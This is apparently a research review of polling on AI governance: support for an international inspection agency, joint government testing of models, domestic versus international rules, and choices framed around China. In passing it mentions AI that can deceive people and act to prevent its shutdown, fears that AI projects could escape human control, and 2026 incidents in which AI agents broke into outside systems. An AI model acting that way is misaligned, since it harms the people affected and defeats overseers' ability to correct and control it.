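The quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown, so high scorers were partly people who had heard about the dangers. These people may have wanted more outside control anyway, so the result doesn't show that people come to prefer international bodies as they learn more about AI.

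An international scientific organisation is also very different from an inspection agency. Respondents may have thought of a physics laboratory such as CERN, or of a committee of professors, and few people would expect either to carry out compulsory inspections. Independent scientific organisations were also popular, and about half of respondents favoured one of the two kinds, so the word "scientific" may have attracted them more than the word "international".

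In July and August 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 213 professors at leading American computer science departments who should regulate AI, in a survey for the news site Axios and two Syracuse University institutes. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* reports that 37% favoured a new federal "Department of AI", while 22% thought a global organisation or treaty was the best option. Another 16% chose Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. About 14% thought that nobody could regulate AI, and 3% that nobody should.

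The university's headline combines support for the new department and the global option, which gives a majority of 59%. Combining the department, Congress and the White House instead gives 57% for the US government. This second grouping is the one that compares national with international control, and the national side leads by more than two to one. However, choosing a federal department as the best option does not mean that a professor rejected a global agency. The survey also predates the first international AI safety summit, and computer science professors have no special expertise in international organisations.

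A conjoint experiment gives a cleaner comparison between the national and international levels. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. Each proposal aimed for either safety or innovation, was written by governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

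On average, making a proposal international increased the chance that people would choose it by about 3 percentage points. Aiming it at safety instead of innovation increased the chance by 12 points. British respondents preferred international regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg did not test an agency, so their result does not contradict PPC's 77%. But it suggests that Americans who supported PPC's agency were mostly attracted by the rules and inspections, and might have liked a national version about as much.

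An agency with real authority would also take some decisions away from national governments. Fathom, a philanthropically funded non-profit that works on AI governance, tested how people react to that in a survey of 2,036 Americans between 29 January and 4 February 2026. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, until its risks are better understood. But Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 47% supported international cooperation, and that support fell to 34% when cooperation meant the United States would cede control.

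Fathom also made people choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control. Coordination won by 49% to 41%, and Republicans were the only group that preferred national control. In PPC's survey, 71% of Republicans had favoured the agency. The surveys were two years apart, and Fathom's respondents did not read a briefing like PPC's. The proposals also differed, because accepting inspections restricts a country's freedom much less than letting others decide what it may build. A Republican could consistently want inspectors to check American AI projects and the US government to keep every decision about them.

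### Do people have a settled view of such an agency?

A sceptic could argue that these percentages mean little, because most people have never thought about an international AI agency and make up an answer when a pollster asks. Sargent and colleagues partly agree. They interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to give one, although some people may have chosen it because they distrusted every institution on the list.

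RAND's results by income support the reading that people chose "none of the above" because they had no opinion. Respondents with household incomes above $50,000 were more likely than the poorest group to choose either of the partnerships over "none of the above". People with more money and education generally offer opinions more readily in surveys. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where everyone had to choose one proposal from each pair, highly educated professionals with high incomes did not differ significantly from other people on national or international regulation. So the richer Americans in RAND's survey may have just been more willing to pick an option.

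Distrust is probably also part of the explanation, since people can want strict oversight of AI and still doubt every institution that offers to provide it. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans, found only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and bodies that combine several kinds of members to manage AI in the public interest.

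The conjoint experiment provides some of the strongest evidence that people hold their views loosely. Respondents chose the proposal in the first position 56% of the time and the one in the second position 44%, although position was unrelated to content. That gap of almost 12 points is about four times as large as the average effect of making a proposal international. Random assignment prevents position from biasing the overall result, but many respondents cannot have felt strongly about their choices if the layout swayed them so easily.

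The preference for international regulation was also 2.8 points stronger when a topic came third in the questionnaire than when it came first, a difference nearly as large as the average preference itself. About 39% of respondents failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Lundgren and Tallberg found slightly stronger preferences among those who passed, so inattentive respondents seem to have added noise without reversing any of the results.

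People supported international regulation of AI before most of them knew much about the technology. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) discusses a Morning Consult poll in which 67% of 2,200 Americans supported international regulation of AI. Of all respondents, 35% supported it strongly and 5% strongly opposed it. The poll took place more than five years before ChatGPT was released, and many respondents admitted that they knew little about AI. They were probably expressing a general belief that someone should keep powerful technology under control, rather than judging a specific agency. Such a belief can be stable even if people have not thought about the institutions.

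PPC's simulation is the best answer to sceptics because respondents heard an argument against the agency before giving their final view. More than half found that argument convincing, yet 77% favoured the agency in the end. At least 27% of all respondents therefore found the argument convincing but still supported the agency, so their support was not merely due to never having heard a reason to oppose it.

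PPC asked for a decision only after the briefing and the arguments, so nobody knows how many people changed their minds, or in which direction. Its respondents supported all nine proposals, with majorities between 72% and 86%, and the agency was in the lower half of that range at 77%. This could mean that voters wanted almost every kind of AI regulation on offer, or that the format made people favourable to whatever PPC described. Support varied between proposals, so respondents were not agreeing entirely by habit, but we can't tell how much of the 77% comes from the format.

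A real political campaign would also be rougher than PPC's simulation, which gave each side of the agency question one argument of similar length. Opponents could repeat their objection for months with the backing of politicians and companies, and voters would hear which party supported the agency and which opposed it. Supporters could campaign too, and an accident with AI might help them more than any argument. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes public opinion on AI as "dynamic", so a result from 2024 may not last.

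Support for oversight seems much firmer than any preference about who should provide it. Americans rate monitoring very highly, but many choose none of the institutions that could do it, and adding one condition in Fathom's survey reduced support for international cooperation by 13 points. Pollsters could test whether support for an agency lasts by asking the same people before a briefing, right after it, and several months later.

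## Do people want governments to test AI models together?

No pollster appears to have published a question about whether governments should test AI models together. Pollsters have often asked whether AI models should be tested before release, and sometimes whether the respondent's own government should test them. Support for testing often exceeds 80%, but it tends to be lower when a government is the tester. These polls don't show whether support would rise or fall if a second government took part.

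### Should anyone test the models?

Few people object to safety tests in principle. In June 2026 the survey company Verasight interviewed 1,690 American adults. Its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share would make companies publish their safety test results.

Most Americans also seem willing to wait for the results. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that "a vast majority" favour making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported this even if it slowed development, according to *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* from the Egyptian news site El Balad. In the same poll, 30% wanted developers to pause work on powerful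 systems until someone could assess their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down for this. Only 19% preferred the current pace or a faster one.

British figures are similar. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025, 87% supported a safety regime for AI development. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that in late 2025, 89% of 1,928 UK adults agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until someone has proved them safe, even if this slows things down. Global Government Forum publishes news for civil servants and does not campaign against superintelligence, so sponsorship probably doesn't fully explain ControlAI's high figure. But people's tendency to agree with survey statements probably raised the 89%.

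Polls show more clearly how firm support is when they offer alternatives. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll of Republican voters conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI safeguards. In the poll, 71% wanted mandatory testing, 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily, and 12% wanted no testing before release. About a fifth of the 88% who wanted some testing would have left the decision to companies.

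### Who should do the testing at home?

Deltapoll surveyed people in nine countries for the British government in October 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI "to ensure it is safe", and whether they would support a government-backed AI safety institute that evaluated powerful AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reports that agreement with expert testing ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. Support for the institute was lower, from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy, with Britain at 62%. The centre's summary does not give separate figures for the United States, which was one of the nine countries, but they must fall within these ranges.

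Chance cannot explain the 14-point gap in Britain. The same 1,090 people answered both questions, so the margin of error on the gap depends on how many of them favoured one kind of tester but not the other. With $a$ for the share who favoured only the experts and $b$ for the share who favoured only the institute, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

The margin is widest if as few people as possible favoured both, which would make $a = 0.38$ and $b = 0.24$, but even then it is only 4.6 points. In Japan, the gap was 8 points and the margin is at most 5.5 points.

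The wording may explain part of the gap, though. The statement about experts implied that their tests would make AI safe, whereas the institute would only check whether AI was safe. Respondents also had to imagine the institute, because Britain only set one up the following month.

An American survey avoids this problem by naming the possible testers in one question. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on the 2025 survey, by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition between countries. Independent experts were the most popular testers (72%), followed by the government (48%) and each company (37%). These figures add up to 157%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. At least 24% wanted experts but not the government to do the testing. More people (54%) said the government should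 make rules for AI companies than said it should test their models.

In Britain, polls found support for testing by the government's institute 20 points higher in 2025 than in 2023. The pollster, the sponsor and the question all changed, so this doesn't show that support grew by that much. ControlAI reports that 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the institute and 74% supported making it a regulator. *UK AI Compass* lends some support to the 74% figure, reporting that 78% want the institute, "or similar", to have real powers to make AI systems safe. The accompanying report, *UK Compass*, draws on a survey of 2,774 UK adults.

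NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a November 2024 survey of a probability panel, in which 58% said an independent regulator should ensure that people use AI safely. This is well below ControlAI's 74%, perhaps because the two surveys used different types of panel. Their subjects also differed, since NatCen's survey was about AI in areas such as policing and healthcare, not just the most advanced models.

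American support for government involvement also depends on what the government would do. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,228 people for the news site Transformer. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported safety requirements under which a government board would have to approve a model before release. Only 56% supported authorising the US AI Safety Institute, which most respondents had probably never heard of. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 59% supported national-security testing by government experts, while 80% in Verasight's survey that month would let the federal government block a risky system.

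These figures for government testers are a better starting point for judging support for joint testing than the 89% for independent review. Many people who want outside experts to check a model don't want their own government to do it, and joint testing would add another government.

### Questions that come close to joint testing

Pollsters seem to have asked little about joint testing. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* lists 1,785 questions and sorts similar ones into 37 groups. One group covers mandatory safety testing (four questions, with average agreement of 76%) and another covers international AI governance (ten questions, 62%), but none covers joint testing. The catalogue may still include a question on it, because the groups contain only 856 of the questions. Each group covers at least two points in time, so a question that a pollster asked only once could easily be among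 the other 929.

Several pollsters surveyed Americans after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, but the three reports cited here mention no question about governments investigating the incidents together or testing the models jointly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a mid-September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll published that week saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In a later survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten respondents considered it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

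A poll on cooperation with China came closer to asking about joint testing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and ReThink Media commissioned YouGov to interview 1,000 registered voters on 10–14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China Review News Agency's *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作* (2026) reports that 82% supported common American and Chinese safety rules to reduce the risk of someone using new technologies to create or alter dangerous pathogens. Governments could agree on such rules and still do all their testing separately. Ahead of a summit between Trump and Xi, NTI's chief executive, Christine Wormuth, recommended sharing best practices for evaluating the biological risks of AI. That is much closer to joint testing, but the published results don't include a question about it.

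The table shows the nearest American questions, including two from surveys on shared standards and on an international agency.

| What respondents considered | Source | Support | Difference from joint testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 2025 | Vigers and Lall | 42%, plus 19% for working only with the closest allies | Concerns building AI, not testing it |
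| US-Chinese safety rules on pathogens, September 2026 | China Review News Agency | 82% | Common rules, with no mention of tests |
| Shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 55% | Each country could test its own models |
| International agency to inspect large-scale AI projects, February 2024 | Kull and colleagues | 77% | A new agency would inspect, under a treaty |

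The Gallup result in the first row may be the most informative about allies. In total, 61% of Americans wanted to develop AI with other countries, while 14% wanted the United States to work alone. Countries would normally learn more about a model by developing it together than by testing it together, so many of the 61% would presumably also accept joint tests. However, respondents may have been thinking of the benefits of pooling money and talent, which are much smaller in joint testing. Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% against 30%).

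### Secrecy, trust and cost

When a national institute tests a model, the developer has to share information with one government. If a second government joins in, someone has to decide what its testers may see. Governments can exchange test methods without revealing much about any particular model. Sharing results is more sensitive, because anyone who reads that a model can help someone attack a power grid also learns which model is worth stealing. Foreign officials could also test the model themselves, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. Even if they used a remote connection and never held the model file, they would learn about the model's abilities and weaknesses before the public did.

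Americans seem happier to share test results than models. Publishing test results, which 89% would require of companies, would let every foreign government read them, although respondents were probably thinking about consumers. But in a June 2024 AIPI poll reported by TIME, 63% would make it illegal to export powerful models to adversaries, and AIPI found the same share in its January 2025 poll for Transformer. Someone could support such a ban and also want British officials to test American models, since Britain is not an adversary and remote testing is not export. Still, a pollster who asked about "sharing AI models" with other governments would probably find much less support than one who asked about sharing test results.

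Joint testing also requires some trust in the other government. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. IT-Online, a South African news site, reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country. An American institute's finding that a model is safe may not reassure people abroad who distrust the United States. But some of them might support joint testing for that reason, since it would let their own government check the American results.

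Pollsters often mention delay as a drawback of testing. They have not asked whether people would accept drawbacks that arise only when governments work together, such as paying for a shared programme or waiting for another country to finish its tests. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports a survey in 34 countries that asked about cooperation more generally, and 55% agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even if this meant compromising on national interests. That majority is much smaller than those for most questions about testing, and the statement was not about AI.

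How much control governments give up also depends on what happens after the tests. They give up little if each makes its own decision about a model, but more if either can stop a release in both countries. The 80% of Americans who would let the federal government block a risky system might not want to give the British or Chinese government the same power. Fathom's respondents were less keen on international cooperation when it meant giving up American control.

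Joint testing could be more popular than testing by one government. More than half of Gallup's respondents did not choose the government as a tester, and some of them might have more trust in a team from two countries, which would be harder for a single president or company to influence. Joint testing by the British and American institutes might be more popular in Britain than in the United States, because only the British respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment leaned towards international regulation.

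## Is support for international rules weaker than support for domestic ones?

When pollsters have asked the same people about both kinds of measure, support has usually been similar. In February 2024, American voters supported an international AI agency slightly more than a new federal one. In Britain, a treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI had as much support as using public policy to prevent superhuman AI. The main exception is a treaty on autonomous weapons, which in 2025 American adults supported somewhat less than most domestic proposals.

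Comparisons within one survey are the most reliable because every question has the same sample, dates and method, while comparisons between polls can be very misleading. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports a poll of 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, conducted on 2–8 February 2026, in which 81% preferred guardrails on AI and 6% preferred no regulation. In a January poll of 2,830 likely voters in ten closely fought House districts, the figures were 81% and 8%. But in June, only 55% of the institute's national sample supported shared international safety standards.

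Support for domestic rules in the February poll was 26 points higher than support for international rules in the June poll, but the questions differed. February respondents only had to prefer guardrails to no regulation at all, whereas June respondents had read an argument against shared standards. The June poll also asked about a domestic measure, national-security testing by government experts, which 59% supported. That was only 4 points more than support for the international rules, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,007 respondents.

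### Nine proposals to American voters

PPC's February 2024 policymaking simulation allows the fullest comparison because it covered seven domestic proposals and two international ones. The table gives Kull and colleagues' results, with the gap between the parties in percentage points.

| Proposal | Level | All | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sharing pornographic deepfakes without consent | Domestic | 86% | 85% | 87% | 2 |
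| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | Domestic | 84% | 83% | 86% | 3 |
| Labels on deepfakes | Domestic | 83% | 83% | 85% | 2 |
| Government tests before release for AI that makes important decisions about people | Domestic | 81% | 76% | 88% | 12 |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | International | 81% | 77% | 85% | 8 |
| Government audits of decision-making AI already in use | Domestic | 77% | 74% | 82% | 8 |
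| Agency to inspect large-scale AI projects | International | 77% | 71% | 84% | 13 |
| New federal agency for AI | Domestic | 74% | 68% | 81% | 13 |
| Disclosure of how companies trained decision-making AI | Domestic | 72% | 67% | 81% | 14 |

Support averaged 80% for the domestic proposals and 79% for the international ones. The international proposals were also not unusually divisive between the parties. Republicans and Democrats nearly agreed about deepfakes but differed by 8 to 14 points on every other proposal. The gap was the same for the federal agency as for the international one, so Republicans who disliked the international agency may have been objecting to regulators in general rather than to foreign ones.

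The international agency had 3 points more support than the federal agency, both overall and within each party. The margin of error on the overall difference is at most about 2.3 points, which assumes that as few people as possible favoured both agencies. The lead is therefore probably real, but it does not necessarily mean that voters preferred an international regulator.

The two agencies had different jobs. The federal agency would monitor how people use AI, define best practices, advise Congress and the president, and enforce existing rules. The international agency would inspect large-scale AI projects, and respondents had just read that some experts feared such projects could escape human control. PPC also pointed out that various federal agencies were already dealing with AI in their own fields, but that no global agreement regulated it. A new federal agency could therefore have seemed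 redundant to someone who saw a gap in international regulation.

The lead also disappeared in the most Republican congressional districts, where 71% favoured the federal agency and 70% the international one. In the most Democratic districts, the international agency led by 79% to 75%. Differences of this size between such small groups could be due to chance.

Respondents did not have to choose between the agencies. Since 77% favoured one and 74% the other, at least 51% favoured both. Some of them may have seen the two as parts of one system, with a federal agency enforcing rules at home and an international agency checking that other countries did the same. If Congress had the money or political will for only one, these results would not show which one voters preferred.

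### The weapons treaty in 2025

The 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) covered the weapons treaty and five of the same domestic proposals. The next table compares support for the treaty with average support for those five proposals, calculated from the figures PPC published for each survey.

| Group | Five domestic proposals, average, 2024 → 2025 | Weapons treaty, 2024 → 2025 |
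|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 79% → 78% | 81% → 74% |
| Republicans | 77% → 82% | 77% → 75% |
| Democrats | 84% → 79% | 85% → 77% |

In 2024, the treaty had about as much support in both parties as the domestic measures did on average. A year and a half later it was 7 points lower among Republicans and 2 points lower among Democrats. The surveys used different samples, so it is hard to say how opinion changed between them, but this does not affect the comparison within 2025. That year, the treaty had less support than four of the five domestic proposals and tied with the fifth, disclosure of training information, at 74%.

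About as many respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing (60% to 64%) as found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing (59% to 69%). Slightly fewer were convinced by the arguments for the treaty (74% to 81%) than by those for the domestic rules (77% to 84%). The treaty's lower support may therefore be due more to less convincing arguments for it than to stronger arguments against it.

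Support for the treaty also varied less with local politics than support for most domestic rules did. The Program for Public Consultation reports that 71% of people in very Republican states and 76% in very Democratic ones favoured the treaty. The gap was 11 points each for government tests, audits and deepfake labels. An international measure can evidently have fewer supporters than a domestic one without being more divisive.

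The treaty was the only international measure in the 2025 survey, which makes its result hard to interpret. It would ban a weapon that the US military was developing, while the domestic proposals covered things like loan decisions and fake videos. Some respondents may have opposed the treaty because they wanted the military to have the weapon, and would have opposed a US law banning the weapon too. PPC did not ask about such a law, so the results can't separate objections to the ban from objections to making it international.

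### Does support depend on how strict a measure is?

The October 2023 poll for ControlAI included mild and strict measures at both the domestic and international levels. Four of them provide a rough test of whether strictness affects support more than scope does.

| Level | Milder measure | Ban on superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| International | Global watchdog to regulate AI: 78% | Treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI: 60% |
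| Domestic | Compulsory registration of large training runs: 74% | Public policy to prevent superhuman AI: 60% |

Support for the ban was 18 points lower than support for the milder measure at the international level, and 14 points lower at the domestic level. The international version of the milder measure had 4 points more support than the domestic version, while the two versions of the ban had equal support. In this poll, strictness seems to have mattered much more than scope. But the pairs don't match perfectly, because a watchdog is a body while registration is a rule, and "public policy" to prevent superhuman AI could include signing a treaty.

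ControlAI's second poll, in January 2025, supports the same conclusion. ControlAI reports that all the questions concerned measures Britain could adopt alone, yet support ranged from 60% to 87%. A safety regime, mandatory testing and legal liability for harms (82%) were among the most popular measures. Fewer people supported monitoring large computing clusters (76%) and licensing (71%), and support was lowest for prohibiting AI that could improve itself (63%) or become smarter than humans (60%). The range among these domestic measures is much wider than any difference between levels in the 2023 poll.

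But strictness does not explain all the differences in support. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, 86% supported a ban on deepfakes, more than supported any of the milder measures. In PPC's survey, bans on pornographic deepfakes, campaign deepfakes and autonomous weapons all had more than 80% support. The least popular of the nine proposals, disclosure, would only require companies to give the government a summary of their training data on request. The more popular testing proposal would let the government keep a program that failed its tests out of general use.

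Support seems to depend more on what a measure would stop than on how strict it is. Few people lose anything from a ban on fake pornography, whereas a ban on superhuman AI could also prevent new medicines or cheaper services. In ControlAI's 2025 poll, 75% wanted to prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, and 60% wanted to prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans. Both measures ban a capability, but an AI system that escapes sounds dangerous by definition, while a very clever one might be useful.

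Other results from 2023 fit this explanation. About 70% thought the government should have the power to prohibit the release of AI models, and 69% wanted limits on models that people do not understand. Either policy could leave the models people find useful available. Only 57% supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities, even though this would restrict developers less than preventing superhuman AI altogether. People may have thought that a slowdown would affect products they already used and that superhuman AI was distant.

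The 18-point gap in British support between the watchdog and the treaty is therefore weak evidence of reluctance about treaties. ControlAI's poll did not include a treaty requiring companies to register large training runs, which might be about as popular as the watchdog, or a watchdog with the power to forbid superhuman AI, which might be no more popular than the treaty.

### The same question in 47 countries

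University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) compares views on international and national regulation more directly, using five statements that begin with the same words. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the research. The survey covered more than 48,000 people, including 1,029 in the UK, between November 2024 and January 2025 (KPMG, 2025).

Respondents said how far they agreed that each of five options should be used to regulate AI systems. Support was highest for international law and regulation (76%), followed by joint regulation by industry, government and regulators (71%) and regulation by the government or existing regulators (69%). Fewer supported regulation by the industry that develops or uses AI (65%) or by a dedicated independent regulator (64%). International law was the most popular option in most countries, and support for it ranged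 from 60% to 86% across countries.

The wording of the options might explain the 7-point lead for international law over government regulators, which is too large to be due to chance in such a large sample. The international option named laws, while the national one named the government. Many people want laws but distrust the politicians and officials who would apply them. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 85% of UK adults wanted strong laws to make companies keep AI safe, and only 10% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly. Yet 80% distrusted the British government's ability to control AI. The international lead might well have been smaller if the Melbourne survey had offered "national laws" as an option.

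Respondents also agreed with these statements rather indiscriminately. Only 70% said that AI regulation was needed, fewer than the 76% who thought international law should regulate AI, so at least 6% chose a form of regulation without agreeing that any was necessary. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, could explain this. Responses to another question showed almost no difference between international standards and rules in general, as 83% would trust an AI system more if it followed international standards and 84% would if laws or policies governed its use.

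Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, interpret the study as showing demand for regulation at both levels. This fits the evidence better than a preference for one level, because at least 45% of respondents agreed with both the international and the government option. The study also found that 83% were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, and people who do not know what their government already does cannot easily judge whether international rules would do it better.

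Americans may be less keen on international law than people elsewhere. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which summarises the American results, lists government regulation, joint regulation with industry and existing regulators among Americans' expectations, but not international law. International law doesn't seem to have been one of their favourite options, but at least 60% of people in every country supported it, so a clear majority of Americans did too.

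### Separating scope from everything else

The comparisons above have a common weakness, which is that the international measure differs from the domestic one in more than its scope. PPC's two agencies, for example, had different tasks and briefings. With $S_{\text{int}}$ and $S_{\text{nat}}$ for the support that each kind of measure receives,

$$S_{\text{int}} - S_{\text{nat}} = \text{effect of scope} + \text{effect of the other differences}.$$

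Separate questions about each measure show only the overall difference in support. An international measure could lead a domestic one by 3 points because people like international rules, or because they prefer its other features enough to outweigh a dislike of international rules.

The conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg solves this problem by choosing each proposal's features at random. Each proposal had an aim, a rule-maker and a scope (national or international), with two options for each. Across the seven countries, respondents saw 256,302 proposals, half of them international. The international proposals were no more likely than the national ones to aim at safety or to come from governments, so any difference in popularity between the two groups comes from scope or chance.

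Lundgren and Tallberg defined national regulation as rules that each country sets for itself, and international regulation as rules that many countries agree on. Before each set of three pairs, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.

Making a proposal international increased its chance of being chosen by 2.9 points on average, but this slightly understates the preference for international rules. The survey software never paired two identical proposals, so the first one in a pair could appear with any of the seven others, three of which had the same scope. Scope could not influence the choice in those pairs. If $p$ is the share of people who chose the international proposal in the remaining pairs, then

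$$\frac{4}{7}(2p-1) = 0.029, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx 0.526.$$

When people had to choose between a national and an international proposal, they therefore chose the international one by about 53% to 47%. By the same calculation, they chose safety over innovation by about 61% to 39%.

The average combines very different results from different countries. The table shows how much each feature of a proposal changed the chance that people would choose it, with the 95% margin of error for scope.

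| Country | International instead of national | Safety instead of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 points (±3.1) | +14.2 points |
| India | +5.4 points (±2.8) | +3.0 points |
| Brazil | +4.6 points (±1.6) | +9.3 points |
| Germany | +4.2 points (±1.3) | +21.0 points |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 points (±2.9) | +22.2 points |
| United States | +0.4 points (±1.3) | +16.8 points |
| China | −4.0 points (±1.3) | +1.3 points |

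The American experiment would probably have detected an average effect larger than about 2 points in either direction. The forced choices in Fox's and Fathom's polls also produced fairly close results. Americans as a whole don't seem to support a proposal less because it is international, at least when nobody mentions a rival or a loss of control.

The British result is less certain. Only 3% of the British respondents had a low level of education, so weighting made some of them count as much as 16 people each, which widened the margin of error. The 3-point difference between Britain and the United States is just within the margin of error, so British people may not be keener than Americans on international rules.

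Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less supportive of international governance because their countries lead in AI. People's views on trade similarly depend on how competitive their country is. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two countries, and of those two, only the Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Germany, India and Britain are also among the world's top ten AI countries, but respondents there did not prefer national rules.

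Respondents' preference for international over national rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Weapons in one country threaten people in others, so it makes sense to want common rules for them. Americans had no significant preference between international and national rules, even for warfare. Large majorities of Americans supported the weapons treaty in PPC's surveys, but the two results are consistent, because someone can support a treaty and be just as happy with a national ban.

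People who thought their country should cooperate on global problems, even if it lost some sovereignty, leaned towards international AI rules. Those who disagreed had almost no preference between international and national rules, although the experiment did not remind them what their country might have to give up.

Respondents also rated every proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). International scope raised the average rating by only 0.06 points and a safety aim by 0.22, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of 4. This helps to explain why large majorities back both domestic and international measures when surveys ask whether people support or oppose them. Most people would support either kind of rule, and their slight preferences show only when they have to choose.

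International scope did not make up for a less popular aim. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that people would choose a national, government-led safety proposal about 56% of the time, compared with 47% for an international, government-led proposal to promote innovation. International scope also had about the same effect on support for safety and innovation proposals, so people did not seem to want international rules only for safety.

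Random variation isolates the effect of the words "international level", but it does not show what people imagine when they read them. One respondent may have pictured an agreement among democracies, another the United Nations, and a third a deal that other countries would break. The proposals did not mention inspectors, penalties or a ban, and none was specifically about frontier AI. Americans who have no preference between national and international rules for AI in policing could still have strong views on who should inspect the most powerful models.

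## Does support hold when the question mentions China?

Most Americans want the government to be careful with AI and also want the United States to stay ahead of China. When pollsters make them choose, they usually pick caution, but the margin ranges from about four to one to a near tie. No pollster appears to have published a question about a treaty with China to limit frontier AI. The closest evidence is a 2024 survey in which 74% of American voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep such an agreement.

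### Wanting both at once

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% of Americans thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Vigers and Lall report that 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. At least 59% must therefore have both considered a US lead important and supported maintaining the rules.

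These answers are compatible if people think the country can follow safety rules and still lead. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not the possibility that China might then overtake the United States. Many respondents also didn't think the country had much of a lead to lose, since 22% thought it was falling behind in AI and only 12% thought it was moving ahead.

Gallup's 79% includes many people who don't feel strongly about the United States leading in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI and another 34% said it was somewhat important. The total of 77% is almost the same as Gallup's figure.

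RAND's spring 2025 survey shows the same difference in intensity. In it, 37% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 10 out of 10, while 48% gave that rating to monitoring the most capable systems. The shares giving a rating of 6 or higher were closer, at 72% for leadership and 78% for monitoring. Respondents were about as concerned about China leading as they were keen on America leading, yet a multinational partnership was still one of their most popular choices to run advanced AI.

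People who knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND concludes that this worry comes from broader views of China, not from fears about AI. If so, teaching people about AI would do little to change how they feel about an agreement with China, but a change in US-China relations might matter a lot.

In polls from autumn 2026, respondents also put caution ahead of competition. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey considered keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans considered it very important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17% considered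 it somewhat important.

CBS News found in mid-September that most Americans thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, even though most also wanted to slow AI down. A country that slows down alone will find it harder to stay ahead. Some respondents may have imagined both countries slowing down, and others may have agreed with two attractive ideas without considering whether they conflict.

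How much importance Americans place on leading varies a lot by party and age. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important. The age gap was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of these answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

### Making people choose

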